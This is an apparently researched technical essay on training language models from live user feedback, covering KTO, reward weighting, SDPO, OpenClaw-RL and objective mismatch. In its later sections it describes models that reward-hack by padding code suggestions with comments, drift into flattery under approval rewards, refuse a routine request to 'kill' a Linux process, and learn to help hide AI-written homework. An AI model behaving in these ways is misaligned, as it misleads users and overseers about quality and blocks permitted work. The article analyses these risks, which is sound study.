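v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β(r_θ − z₀)) if the user rated the response good

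v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r_θ)) if the user rated it bad

- r_θ is log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model.
- z₀ is the reference point, the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference model.
- β sets how quickly the value v levels off as a response moves away from the reference point.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") examples.
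- λ_y is whichever of those two weights applies, and only keeps the loss from going negative.

With both weights set to 1 and β to 0.1, a praised response has a loss of 0.5 before training, when r_θ and z₀ are both zero. If training makes each token of a 100-token response about 10.5% more likely, r_θ rises to 10 and the loss falls to 0.27. But if the policy has changed so much overall that z₀ is also 10, the loss is back at 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues' intuition is that crude changes don't reduce the loss, so the model has to learn what was specifically good about the praised response.

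Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling many new responses, which is slow. KTO instead uses a biased estimate that takes little compute. It matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero.

The λ weights compensate for an imbalance between good and bad ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight on good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total on bad ones. If a product gets ten thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, each thumbs-down would then count about seven to ten times as much as each thumbs-up.

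KTO, which trains on single ratings, matched or beat DPO, which trains on preference pairs, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with KTO on only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Its answers beat the original fine-tuning answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. The margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude that single ratings did about as well as pairs. But the researchers made most of their ratings by splitting existing preference pairs, marking the winner good and the loser bad. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from a self-selected group of users, so they are probably a worse sample.

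KTO has some protection against bad labels. An example has almost no effect on the weights when its rating conflicts strongly with the current policy, such as a thumbs-up on a response the policy is now very unlikely to produce. This helps with accidental clicks, though Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the model may also ignore hard examples it needs to learn from. It shouldn't help much with flattery, because users who prefer agreeable answers do so consistently, and KTO with equal weights favours the majority when ratings conflict.

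KTO can train on responses from any model, including old ones. A developer can also run it in rounds, collecting new ratings on the latest checkpoint each time. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with simulated users.

### Adding a user reward to other rewards

Training a reward model on user signals, as Meta did with heart reactions, makes it easy to combine user approval with other goals, because every goal can then score any response. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the general form:

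R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Each r is one reward, such as helpfulness, safety or predicted approval, and each w is the weight the developer gives it. Han and colleagues at Meta used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and up to 0.3 for predicted hearts. However, they applied each reward to its own set of prompts and did not add all three for every response.

A reward's influence on training can depend on how much it varies as well as on its weight. In GRPO, a widely used version of the policy gradient, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts their average total reward from each response's total and divides by the standard deviation. Only differences between responses then matter, so a reward that varies a lot has more influence than its weight suggests. If two unrelated rewards each have a weight of 0.5, and one has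 three times the standard deviation of the other, it supplies 90% of the variance in the total. *AeSlides* (2026), which trained a model to lay out presentation slides using four rewards, found that a reward with about three times the spread of the others dominated training.

Adding a reward also dilutes the existing ones. Suppose a model is trained only on an accuracy reward, and developers add an approval reward that has equal weight and spread and is uncorrelated with the first. The standard deviation of the total reward rises by a factor of 1.41, so after dividing by it, the same gain in accuracy counts for only 71% of what it did before, even though its weight is unchanged. OpenAI believes that its April 2025 changes to GPT-4o, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Dilution may have contributed,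 but OpenAI's account doesn't include the reward weights needed to check.

Adding rewards together causes two further problems. First, a response that scores 2 for approval and 0 for accuracy has the same total as one that scores 1 for each, so training treats them alike. *GDPO* (2026) reduces this problem by normalising each reward separately before adding them. Second, rewards often overlap. People tend to like helpful answers, so a helpfulness reward and an approval reward partly measure the same thing. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) shows that a weighted sum counts the shared part once for each reward that contains it. The paper proposes a correction, but in a test with two nearly identical rewards, the correction drove down the one with the smaller weight.

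### What it costs to learn from live users

Individual reactions are noisy. Two programmers may respond differently to the same line of code, and the same programmer may respond differently on a bad day. Measuring one acceptance rate of about 40% to within one percentage point takes roughly 9,200 suggestions, and an update has to estimate much more than one rate. Tab has enough traffic for this. Jackson and colleagues report that for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, the objective is noisy even with on-policy data, and they need large batches to see any progress. A company with few users might wait weeks for a usable batch, and by then the older data in it would be stale.

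Long tasks make each reaction harder to use. In the policy gradient, one reward multiplies the adjustment for every token in the response. This is tolerable for a single line of code, but some runs are much longer. In a talk on Composer published by AI Engineer, the speaker describes runs with hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens and hundreds of tool calls (requests such as reading a file or running a command). If the user is unhappy at the end, training makes all of those steps less likely, including the many that were fine. Good steps also appear in successful runs, so the errors eventually average out, but this takes even more data.

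*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. The model recomputes the probability of each token in its response with and without the information an automatic checker used, and the tokens whose probabilities change most get most of the credit or blame. This sped up learning on database queries and tool calls. A thumbs-down alone contains no such information. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will be judging a finished result.

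The last drawback is that users must sometimes see suggestions that the model predicts they will reject. A policy gradient can only use feedback on responses the model gives, so the model has to keep trying responses whose outcome is uncertain. When Tab shows nothing, Cursor never finds out whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. Suppose the model has learned to show nothing in a situation where the acceptance probability p was 0.2, and p later rises to 0.4 because programmers' habits have changed. Showing nothing still earns 0, and training can't detect the change unless the model sometimes makes suggestions in that situation.

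de Moor and colleagues met this problem directly. Training a new filter on unbiased data meant switching the existing one off, and this made the product so much worse that they had to make do with a much smaller training set. An unwanted line of code costs its reader a second or two. The same kind of trial in a chatbot could mean giving someone an untested style of medical or personal advice to see how they react, and *GrowthHacker* (2025) makes the general point that a faulty change in a live experiment can harm the people assigned to it.

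A developer can avoid much of this by keeping users' live reactions out of the reward. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how another language model graded each suggestion during the latest Copilot model's training. The public saw only the few candidates that had passed benchmarks and internal trials. The benchmarks did not fully predict how users would react, and internal testers found that an early version put correct code a line or more away from where it belonged, a fault that had not shown up in the benchmarks or the live experiments.

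## Training on what users say next

A user's next message often shows which part of an answer was wrong, and a language model can usually repair its answer once that message is in its context. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to train the repair into the model's weights, so that later users get the better answer the first time. The papers also test directly whether users' replies are too noisy to learn from.

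### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the same model twice. It first answers the user in the ordinary way. When the user's next message arrives, the training program adds it to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message that should guide the answer. The model then recomputes the probability of each token it has already written, without writing anything new. The learning signal for each token is the change in its log-probability:

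A_i = log[π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, y_i is the answer's i-th token, y_<i is the part of the answer before that token, and o is the user's next message. A_i replaces the reward in the policy gradient. Training therefore raises the probability of tokens that look better in hindsight and lowers that of tokens that look worse.

In one of their examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.70, the comma after it 0.60, and "water" after the comma 0.80. With the complaint in the prompt, suppose these become 0.80, 0.06 and 0.60. (All six probabilities are invented.) The signals are then:

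- "YES": log(0.80/0.70) = +0.13
- the comma: log(0.06/0.60) = −2.30
- "water": log(0.60/0.80) = −0.29

Training slightly reinforces "YES" and strongly discourages the comma, which makes the model more likely to stop after one word. The penalty on "water" is small because something has to follow the comma. A thumbs-down would have penalized all of these tokens equally, including the correct "YES".

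The method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities, and here the teacher is the same model with the user's reply in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, the token-by-token update above equals an update that directly trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

SDPO needs no separate step to decide which messages contain feedback. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero throughout the email, because the question was irrelevant to how the email should be written.

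### Results on logged conversations

For their main test, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of the WildChat collection. Its curators kept roughly 3% of WildChat, choosing conversations in which users seemed dissatisfied or asked for changes. The 14,000 conversations contained about 50,000 answers that users replied to. The team also trained Qwen3-8B on an uncurated random sample of the same size.

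| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Qwen3-8B after uncurated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 14.0 |
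| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on every benchmark. The smaller one gained a lot on general requests but lost about an eighth of its score on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less reliable at working out what a follow-up message implies about the earlier answer. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 gained at most 1.8 points on any benchmark.

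The models were not simply copying the logged answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on those answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

The training was offline, though. The Qwen models rescored logged answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the users were reacting to other models' text. The dataset also lacked the original token probabilities needed to compute importance weights. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from old conversations, but not that a deployed model would keep improving over repeated rounds of answering users and training on their reactions.

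A later test found no improvement. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran SDPO on 15,000 examples from WildFB, another dataset derived from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval, from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval and from 62.3 to 60.5 on MMLU-Pro. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model also got worse on all three benchmarks.

Li and colleagues used different examples from the original test and trained only a small adapter. They also had less reason to tune SDPO well, because they were comparing it with their own method. Even before training, Qwen3-8B scored about five points lower on AlpacaEval in their setup, so the evaluations can't have been identical. Still, SDPO isn't yet dependable on real conversations. Most of its original gains for Qwen3-8B were between one and three points, and on a related dataset the gains turned into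 losses of similar size.

### Does the method maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user really values an answer. They make two main assumptions. The first is that users are more likely to send messages that serve their interests:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

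Here p(o | x) is how likely the message is before taking the answer into account, and r(x, y, o) is the value to the user of sending message o after answer y. The second is that the model treats the message as evidence and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

π_θ(y | x, o) ∝ π_θ(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

If r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over the messages the user might send, then the average signal for a whole answer is

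r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

This is the hidden reward minus a term that varies with the answer y, because Z depends on y. In the derivation of DPO, the corresponding term depended only on the prompt, so it dropped out when comparing two answers. Here it remains, and it can cancel the difference in hidden reward between them.

Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often. Users reply "thanks" to A 90% of the time and "that's wrong" the other 10%, and these rates are reversed for B. Overall, each message is equally common. The average signal for both answers is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Under these assumptions, the signal measures how much an answer changes what the user says next, whether the change is towards gratitude or anger.

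Under Bayes' rule, a message such as "that's wrong" raises the probability that the model gave a bad answer before it. SDPO avoids this effect in practice by prompting the model to use the message as guidance, so the model gives more probability to a better answer. The method depends on the model's ability to act on corrections, which the derivation leaves out. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the model of user behaviour as highly stylised and offer the result as an interpretation, which seems appropriate.

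Even a perfect version of the argument would only show that training gives users what they want. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model says Canberra, and the user replies that it's Sydney. If that reply lowers the model's probability of "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.40 (again, invented numbers), the signal is −0.87, and training makes the correct answer less likely for the next person who asks. If the probability stays at 0.95, the signal is zero and the reply has no effect. So the more a mistaken reply already sways the model, the more training on it pushes the model away from the correct answer.

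A user who wants flattery is a harder case, because nobody has made a mistake. Suppose someone shares a short story, gets a fair criticism of its slow opening and replies that they were hoping for encouragement. In hindsight, given that reply, the critical sentences look worse, so training makes them rarer. The update has succeeded by the standard of hidden reward, because the user did want praise.

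Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and that users could reward misleading answers through repeated interaction. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to govern how the model interprets a reply, but their experiments don't test this. The idea is promising for the Canberra case, where a principle such as "don't abandon a correct fact" clearly applies. It is less obvious what principle would distinguish a writer who needs encouragement from one who needs to hear about the opening.

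### Scores and hints in OpenClaw-RL

In SDPO, the model itself interprets the user's reply while rescoring the answer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate judge model to interpret replies. The system trains OpenClaw, an agent that does tasks on its user's computer. A server runs the model, records each user's messages and trains the model in the background after every 16 samples, so people can keep working while the weights change.

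The judge reads each answer together with what came next, either a user's message or the output of a tool. It gives +1 if the task moved forward, −1 if the result was wrong or unwanted, and 0 if the evidence is unclear. It also decides whether the next message contains a useful correction. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as an instruction to check a file before editing it. One loss combines the two:

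L = w_score · L_score + w_hint · L_hint

Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. L_score is a policy gradient loss that applies the judge's score to the whole answer. L_hint rescores the answer much as SDPO does, but with the hint in the prompt instead of the user's raw message. It also caps each change in log-probability at 1 in either direction, so the comma in the water example would count as −1 instead of −2.30. The judge can score nearly every turn, but only some turns produce a hint, which carries more detail than a score.

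The scoring rule is crude. The judge's instructions include the line "A change request IS negative feedback". Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan. Under this rule, a good recipe would score −1 in that case.

Hints can also be wrong. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), which tests a related method for agents, finds that roughly a third of the hints a model writes about its own work are incorrect or empty. Wang and colleagues have the judge write three hints and keep the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. This made training faster and more stable. With a larger model, users needed about 12 sessions to get the behaviour they wanted when hints were selected this way, and 16 with either randomly picked hints or none. But the rule doesn't check accuracy, and it would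 easily select an empty hint because such a hint changes almost nothing.

In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-32B simulated three users working on school maths problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, without bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted marking that was at least 100 tokens long, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!". The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the model being trained to satisfy a user's preference in its first response, three sessions in a row.

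| Method | Sessions needed, one shared model | Sessions needed, a separate model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints clearly beat using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, the combination was no faster than keeping notes, which leaves the weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that notes take up space in every later prompt. A developer would have to weigh that drawback against the risk of changing the weights, which is harder to inspect and undo.

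These results would probably be worse with real users. Each simulated user had one fixed preference and stated it whenever the agent fell short. When Li and colleagues had another model assess two sets of training logs, it found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Matching the types of task across the two sets barely narrowed the gap.

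The student example also shows that a training loop can work as designed while serving a doubtful purpose. The judge checks whether the agent fulfilled the user's intent, and the student wanted to hide the use of AI in homework, so successful training made the model better at concealing it.

### Rewriting the answer for a particular user

A developer can also have the model write an improved answer and train on the comparison with the original. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with WildChat in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. When a user's follow-up contained feedback, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the earlier answer using that feedback. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

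The researchers also gave the model a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from past conversations. For requests without feedback, they generated 64 candidate answers, gave a reward model the persona to score them, and trained on the best and worst.

An AI judge compared the Llama model's answers with the original ChatGPT answers. The original Llama won 32.5% of comparisons, and training it on rewrites raised this to 52.0%. Training it on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised it to 46.3%, so about 14 of the 20 percentage points came from having the model try again and about six came from the feedback. In a study with ten participants, people preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

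Jin and colleagues also used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. This filtering raised the improvement on this type of evaluation from 2.5 points to 23.4. Scores from a reward model trained earlier on other people's preferences can therefore block a change prompted by a user's message. That gives some protection against mistaken corrections, provided the scores are more accurate than the user's judgment.

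Filtering may have mattered so much because the users were responding to different answers from the ones in the training data. To avoid training on GPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama regenerate all the assistant's answers. If a user complained that ChatGPT's answer was too vague, Llama's replacement may not have had that problem. The data was also fixed, as in SDPO's main test. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a live loop, where complaints would refer to the answers the model actually gave, but they haven't tested one.

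### Who receives the correction

Changing shared weights affects every user by default, so a method needs a way to limit where a correction applies. Otherwise, one user's request for a vegan pasta recipe could change the pasta recipes that everyone gets.

SDPO sets no explicit limit on where an update applies. Each update is tied to the conversation that produced it, but it also affects whatever the model treats as similar. In one example, a user asks for an email to be rewritten formally, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative signals. Kleine Buening and colleagues say this is meant to make that user's future work emails more formal. If the weights are shared, everyone else who asks for a work email gets a more formal one too.

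Their personalisation tests avoided this by giving each simulated user a separate model. A Qwen3-4B model trained for a user who liked short, casual summaries beat its original version over 85% of the time after 50 interactions, or about three updates. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. This is useful for one person whose tastes change. But if two people with opposite tastes shared a model, it would receive conflicting feedback at once and might settle on a compromise or swing between their preferences.

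OpenClaw-RL's three users shared a model, and training together was faster than training separately. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three goals reinforce each other, but sharing also gave the model three users' data to learn from. The users never really disagreed, since one did homework, another marked it and the third wrote comments, so the model could learn a different style for each kind of task. Two students with opposite formatting preferences would be a much better test of whether one person's corrections worsen another's answers.

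Such disagreements are common. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones. They use personas to try to accommodate these differences. All users share the same weights, but the model learns to associate a preference with a description of the person who holds it, so a correction can mainly affect people with similar descriptions. The trained model also behaved differently without a persona, so the separation isn't complete. Training on 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten, presumably because ten people's habits don't represent everyone else's.

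Corrections about a task are easier to share across users than corrections about taste. In Dong and colleagues' text games, the rules were the same for every player, so a lesson from one game could help in the others. They prompted the model for lessons that would apply beyond the current map. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, training on these lessons raised the pass rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training on the raw game logs left it at 7.8%.

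Training the model on its own responses also better preserved its other abilities. Its ability to follow instructions stayed close to the starting level, whereas training on responses from a copy with the lessons in its prompt steadily reduced that ability. So a correction can be limited to one kind of task, at least when the task has fixed rules. In a chat product, a lesson such as "users prefer short answers" would look as general as a rule of the game but would be wrong for half the users.

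Li and colleagues try to make this distinction before training. Their method, SLIFT, splits a reply into separate points and sorts each by whether the original request already required it:

- A **Fix** is something every fully valid answer needed, such as a correct date.
- A **Spec** is compatible with the request but optional, such as an analogy from cooking.
- A **Null** gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

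When Qwen3-8B sorted the real feedback in WildFB, 19% of the points were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls. By this standard, only about a fifth of what users said should change the default answer. An independent AI judge agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels in each category, so some personal preferences will still be mislabeled as Fixes.

SLIFT trains two adapters on the same frozen model. The first learns from Fixes through a version of SDPO, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. It writes a draft answer. The second learns from Specs. It reads the request and the draft, then either keeps the draft or suggests a small addition. On real feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4 and its AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7, with almost no change on MMLU-Pro.

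When Li and colleagues removed that separation and trained Specs into the default answer along with Fixes, the scores fell back to 82.9 and 44.6, almost where they had started. Ignoring Specs altogether gave 84.4 and 47.0, so for this model, learning nothing from optional requests was better than applying them to everyone.

SLIFT still doesn't personalise responses. The second adapter receives the request and the draft but not the user's identity, and its instructions are not to assume preferences that the request doesn't reveal. It could suggest a plant-based recipe to someone who mentions cooking for vegans, but a vegan who only asks for pasta would have to correct the model every time unless the product also kept a memory or a personal adapter for that user.

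## What objective mismatch means and how it could arise

Even if a developer could sort every correction perfectly, they would still be training the model on what users ask for, and developers also have other goals, such as accuracy and safety. Training optimizes numerical measures that stand in for those goals, and a measure can improve while the goal does not. Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling*.

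The term comes from research on agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions and use those predictions to plan. Engineers train the predictor for accuracy, but they want an agent that completes its task. A robot arm's predictor could be right almost all the time but wrong about the moment the gripper closes, which determines whether the arm drops a cup.

In RLHF, success at training the reward model doesn't guarantee success at training the policy, and neither guarantees good results on later tests such as benchmarks. Lambert and Calandra trace the mismatch to the unproven assumption that a policy with a higher reward-model score will also do better in later evaluation. Reward models often match only 60% to 75% of human choices outside their training data, where guessing would match 50%. As one symptom of the mismatch, the chat version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill"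 a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program.

DPO has no separate reward model, which removes one possible source of objective mismatch. The developer still has to choose the preference data and the tests, and either can fail to reflect what users need.

### Four gaps

Once live users are involved, the term covers at least four gaps, and closing one may do nothing for the others.

A reward model's score can rise while the responses get worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes this to a shift in the data. The reward model learns from an earlier policy's responses. As training changes the policy, its responses stop resembling those examples, and the reward model's scores become less accurate.

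Meta ran into this with the chatbot behind the user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the chatbot, which Meta optimised for engagement. Before each release, the team measured how often a reward model meant to predict engagement rated the new version's responses above the old one's. On user conversations, version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons, while successful versions usually won 50% to 65%. In a week-long A/B test, however, version 12 reduced engagement per active user by 2.9%.

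Reward models also go out of date. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred response in exactly half of the live-chat comparisons from November, no better than chance. A later reward model, trained on the November data as well, got 62.8% of them right.

A model can pass an offline test and still disappoint users. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* reports that Cursor's live experiments catch cases where an agent's output looks correct to an automatic grader but feels worse to the developer using it. Training data can mislead in a similar way. GitHub first used pull requests, which are finished proposals for changing code, to train its model for predicting a programmer's next edit. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests omit the intermediate steps and contain almost no examples of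 when to leave code unchanged.

Annotators judge responses by written guidelines, while users choose whether and when to give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and gave one to the final answer instead. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks or good night, so the model learned to score flattery highly.

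In a small comparison, though, the models' predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation correlated highly with the scores of the reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Even when the gap is small on average, it can matter a great deal in particular situations. Meta used the predicted signals to help choose examples for fine-tuning, but not in the reward for reinforcement learning.

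**Users' signals and users' interests.** Someone can be pleased with a response that later does them harm. *Who's in Charge?* describes Claude users who sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted, and then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly". A user could have given the draft a thumbs-up before regretting the message. Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of 1.5 million conversations, but that is probably an underestimate, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. This also makes the gap between users' signals and their interests the hardest to measure.

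### Reward hacking, forgetting and changing requests

Objective mismatch is a difference between what a reward measures and what it is meant to promote, and it can exist before training starts. Reward hacking is behavior a model learns because of that mismatch. In early reinforcement learning runs for Copilot's code completions, GitHub found that the model was writing overlong suggestions with too many comments. This padding was reward hacking, which the model learned because the reward measured something different from what helped programmers.

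Mismatch can also do harm without reward hacking, since a model that praises a user who wants praise is doing what an approval reward encourages.

Some unwanted habits don't come from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward model scored, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

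Forgetting is a separate problem, because a model can lose an ability when new training alters the weights that supported it, even if the old and new goals are compatible. Version 7 of Meta's character chatbot scored 50.5% on a set of hard maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. A chatbot doesn't have to be worse at maths to be engaging, so this looks more like forgetting than conflict. Developers can often limit forgetting by mixing older training examples back in, as Meta did. That wouldn't remove a true conflict, because the same response would still score well on one goal and badly on the other.

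Ratings can also change because users ask for different things. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's ratings are positive on coding questions and 70% on relationship advice. If advice grows from 10% to 40% of rated conversations and coding makes up the rest, the overall share of positive ratings falls from 88% to 82%, even though the model hasn't changed.

A developer can check for this by comparing conversations on the same topic. *Who's in Charge?* made this comparison using more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions. Between late 2024 and late 2025, interactions with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common. High-risk topics took up a growing share of the sample, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The people leaving feedback may have changed too, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the model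 got worse. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may disappear, leaving troubling conversations as a larger share of the remaining feedback.

### How a small approval reward can change the answer

Suppose a developer scores each answer with H + wS. H is the offline score, S is predicted user approval, and w is the weight on approval. The model can choose between two answers to someone who wants an opinion on a business plan:

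- A candid answer has H = 0.70 and S = 0.40.
- An agreeable answer has H = 0.60 and S = 0.80.

The candid answer's reward is 0.70 + 0.40w, and the agreeable answer's is 0.60 + 0.80w. The rewards are equal when 0.10 = 0.40w, or w = 0.25. The candid answer has the higher reward below that weight, and the agreeable one does above it.

A KL penalty makes the change gradual. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). The values in the last column below are for a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often.

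| w | Reward for candid answer | Reward for agreeable answer | Share of candid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 73% |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 27% |

So the agreeable answer becomes more common well before w reaches 0.25, even though the candid answer still earns the higher reward.

A developer could easily miss the conflict. Suppose the model starts with a clumsy answer that has H = 0.50 and S = 0.30. Training with w = 0.10 and, for simplicity, no KL penalty moves it to the candid answer, and both scores rise. The developer might conclude that approval and quality go together, and therefore raise w to 0.50. The model then switches to the agreeable answer, which lowers H from 0.70 to 0.60.

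Gains in both scores at a low weight show only that the model had room to improve on both. Once that room is gone, a higher weight can raise approval only by lowering quality. Comparing the new model with the original wouldn't reveal the loss either, because the agreeable answer still beats the clumsy one on both scores. The developer would need to compare the new model with one trained on H alone. In an experiment with heart reactions, Meta's researchers found a trade-off of this kind when they raised the weight on predicted hearts.

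The example does not show which answer is better for the user, because H is only an estimate. If annotators overvalue bluntness, the agreeable answer may be better.

### The argument for risk

The case for worrying about live feedback can be put as three premises:

1. Users' signals differ from users' interests.
2. Optimisation seeks out the difference.
3. Existing tests miss the result.

None of the three conditions holds for every product, but where all three do, the developer will probably train the model to do things that are bad for users and release it without noticing the problem.

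### Does live feedback repair more than it breaks?

Users' feedback sometimes differs from their interests, as in experiments where people rated flattering replies more highly. The best argument for training on live feedback anyway is that the alternatives are worse. Annotators don't have the user's problem, and simulated users may behave very differently from real ones, so live feedback could remove more mismatch than it creates. Cursor makes this argument for training its coding agent on real users.

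Simulated users seem to be poor substitutes for real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models simulating users on the same kinds of task. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how this affects training. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user each copy talked to. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real people's messages from WildChat. The team then had 283 participants talk to the assistants and choose between them.

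People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained original 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic simulator to the original 58.1% of the time. On a separate benchmark, the realistic simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and role play, with no significant difference in maths or coding.

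These results favour using real behaviour in training, but they don't show that developers need to reward approval. AI judges supplied the reward for every assistant Suh and colleagues trained, and the human data only made the practice conversations more lifelike. Similarly, when Meta trained the same checkpoint on two sets of prompts, those from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than those from older versions. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of live data by training on what users ask, without rewarding the model for pleasing them.

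Feedback on the answers themselves can also help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' complaints helped models fix errors they would otherwise have missed. Lambert and Calandra note that retraining reward models on user data lets a developer correct mismatch over successive releases, and that OpenAI used this approach to make ChatGPT less evasive and verbose. But they warn that retraining adds a second feedback loop, which makes the goals harder to design.

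The objection holds against anyone who treats offline goals as the correct ones. Live feedback can narrow the gaps between annotators and users and between tests and real use, but it can't by itself narrow the gap between signals and users' interests, because it is itself the signal that may differ from those interests. I expect it to help most where users soon find out whether an answer worked, as with code, and least with advice whose effects take months to appear.

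### How hard does optimisation push?

Suppose a model can give 100 different answers to a question. Users' ratings match the quality of 99 of them, but users overrate the other one, which is flattering. Picking an answer at random gives the flattering one only 1% of the time, while always picking the top-rated answer may give it every time. Training on ratings is more like always picking the top-rated answer, so a rare error in the ratings can become common behaviour in the model.

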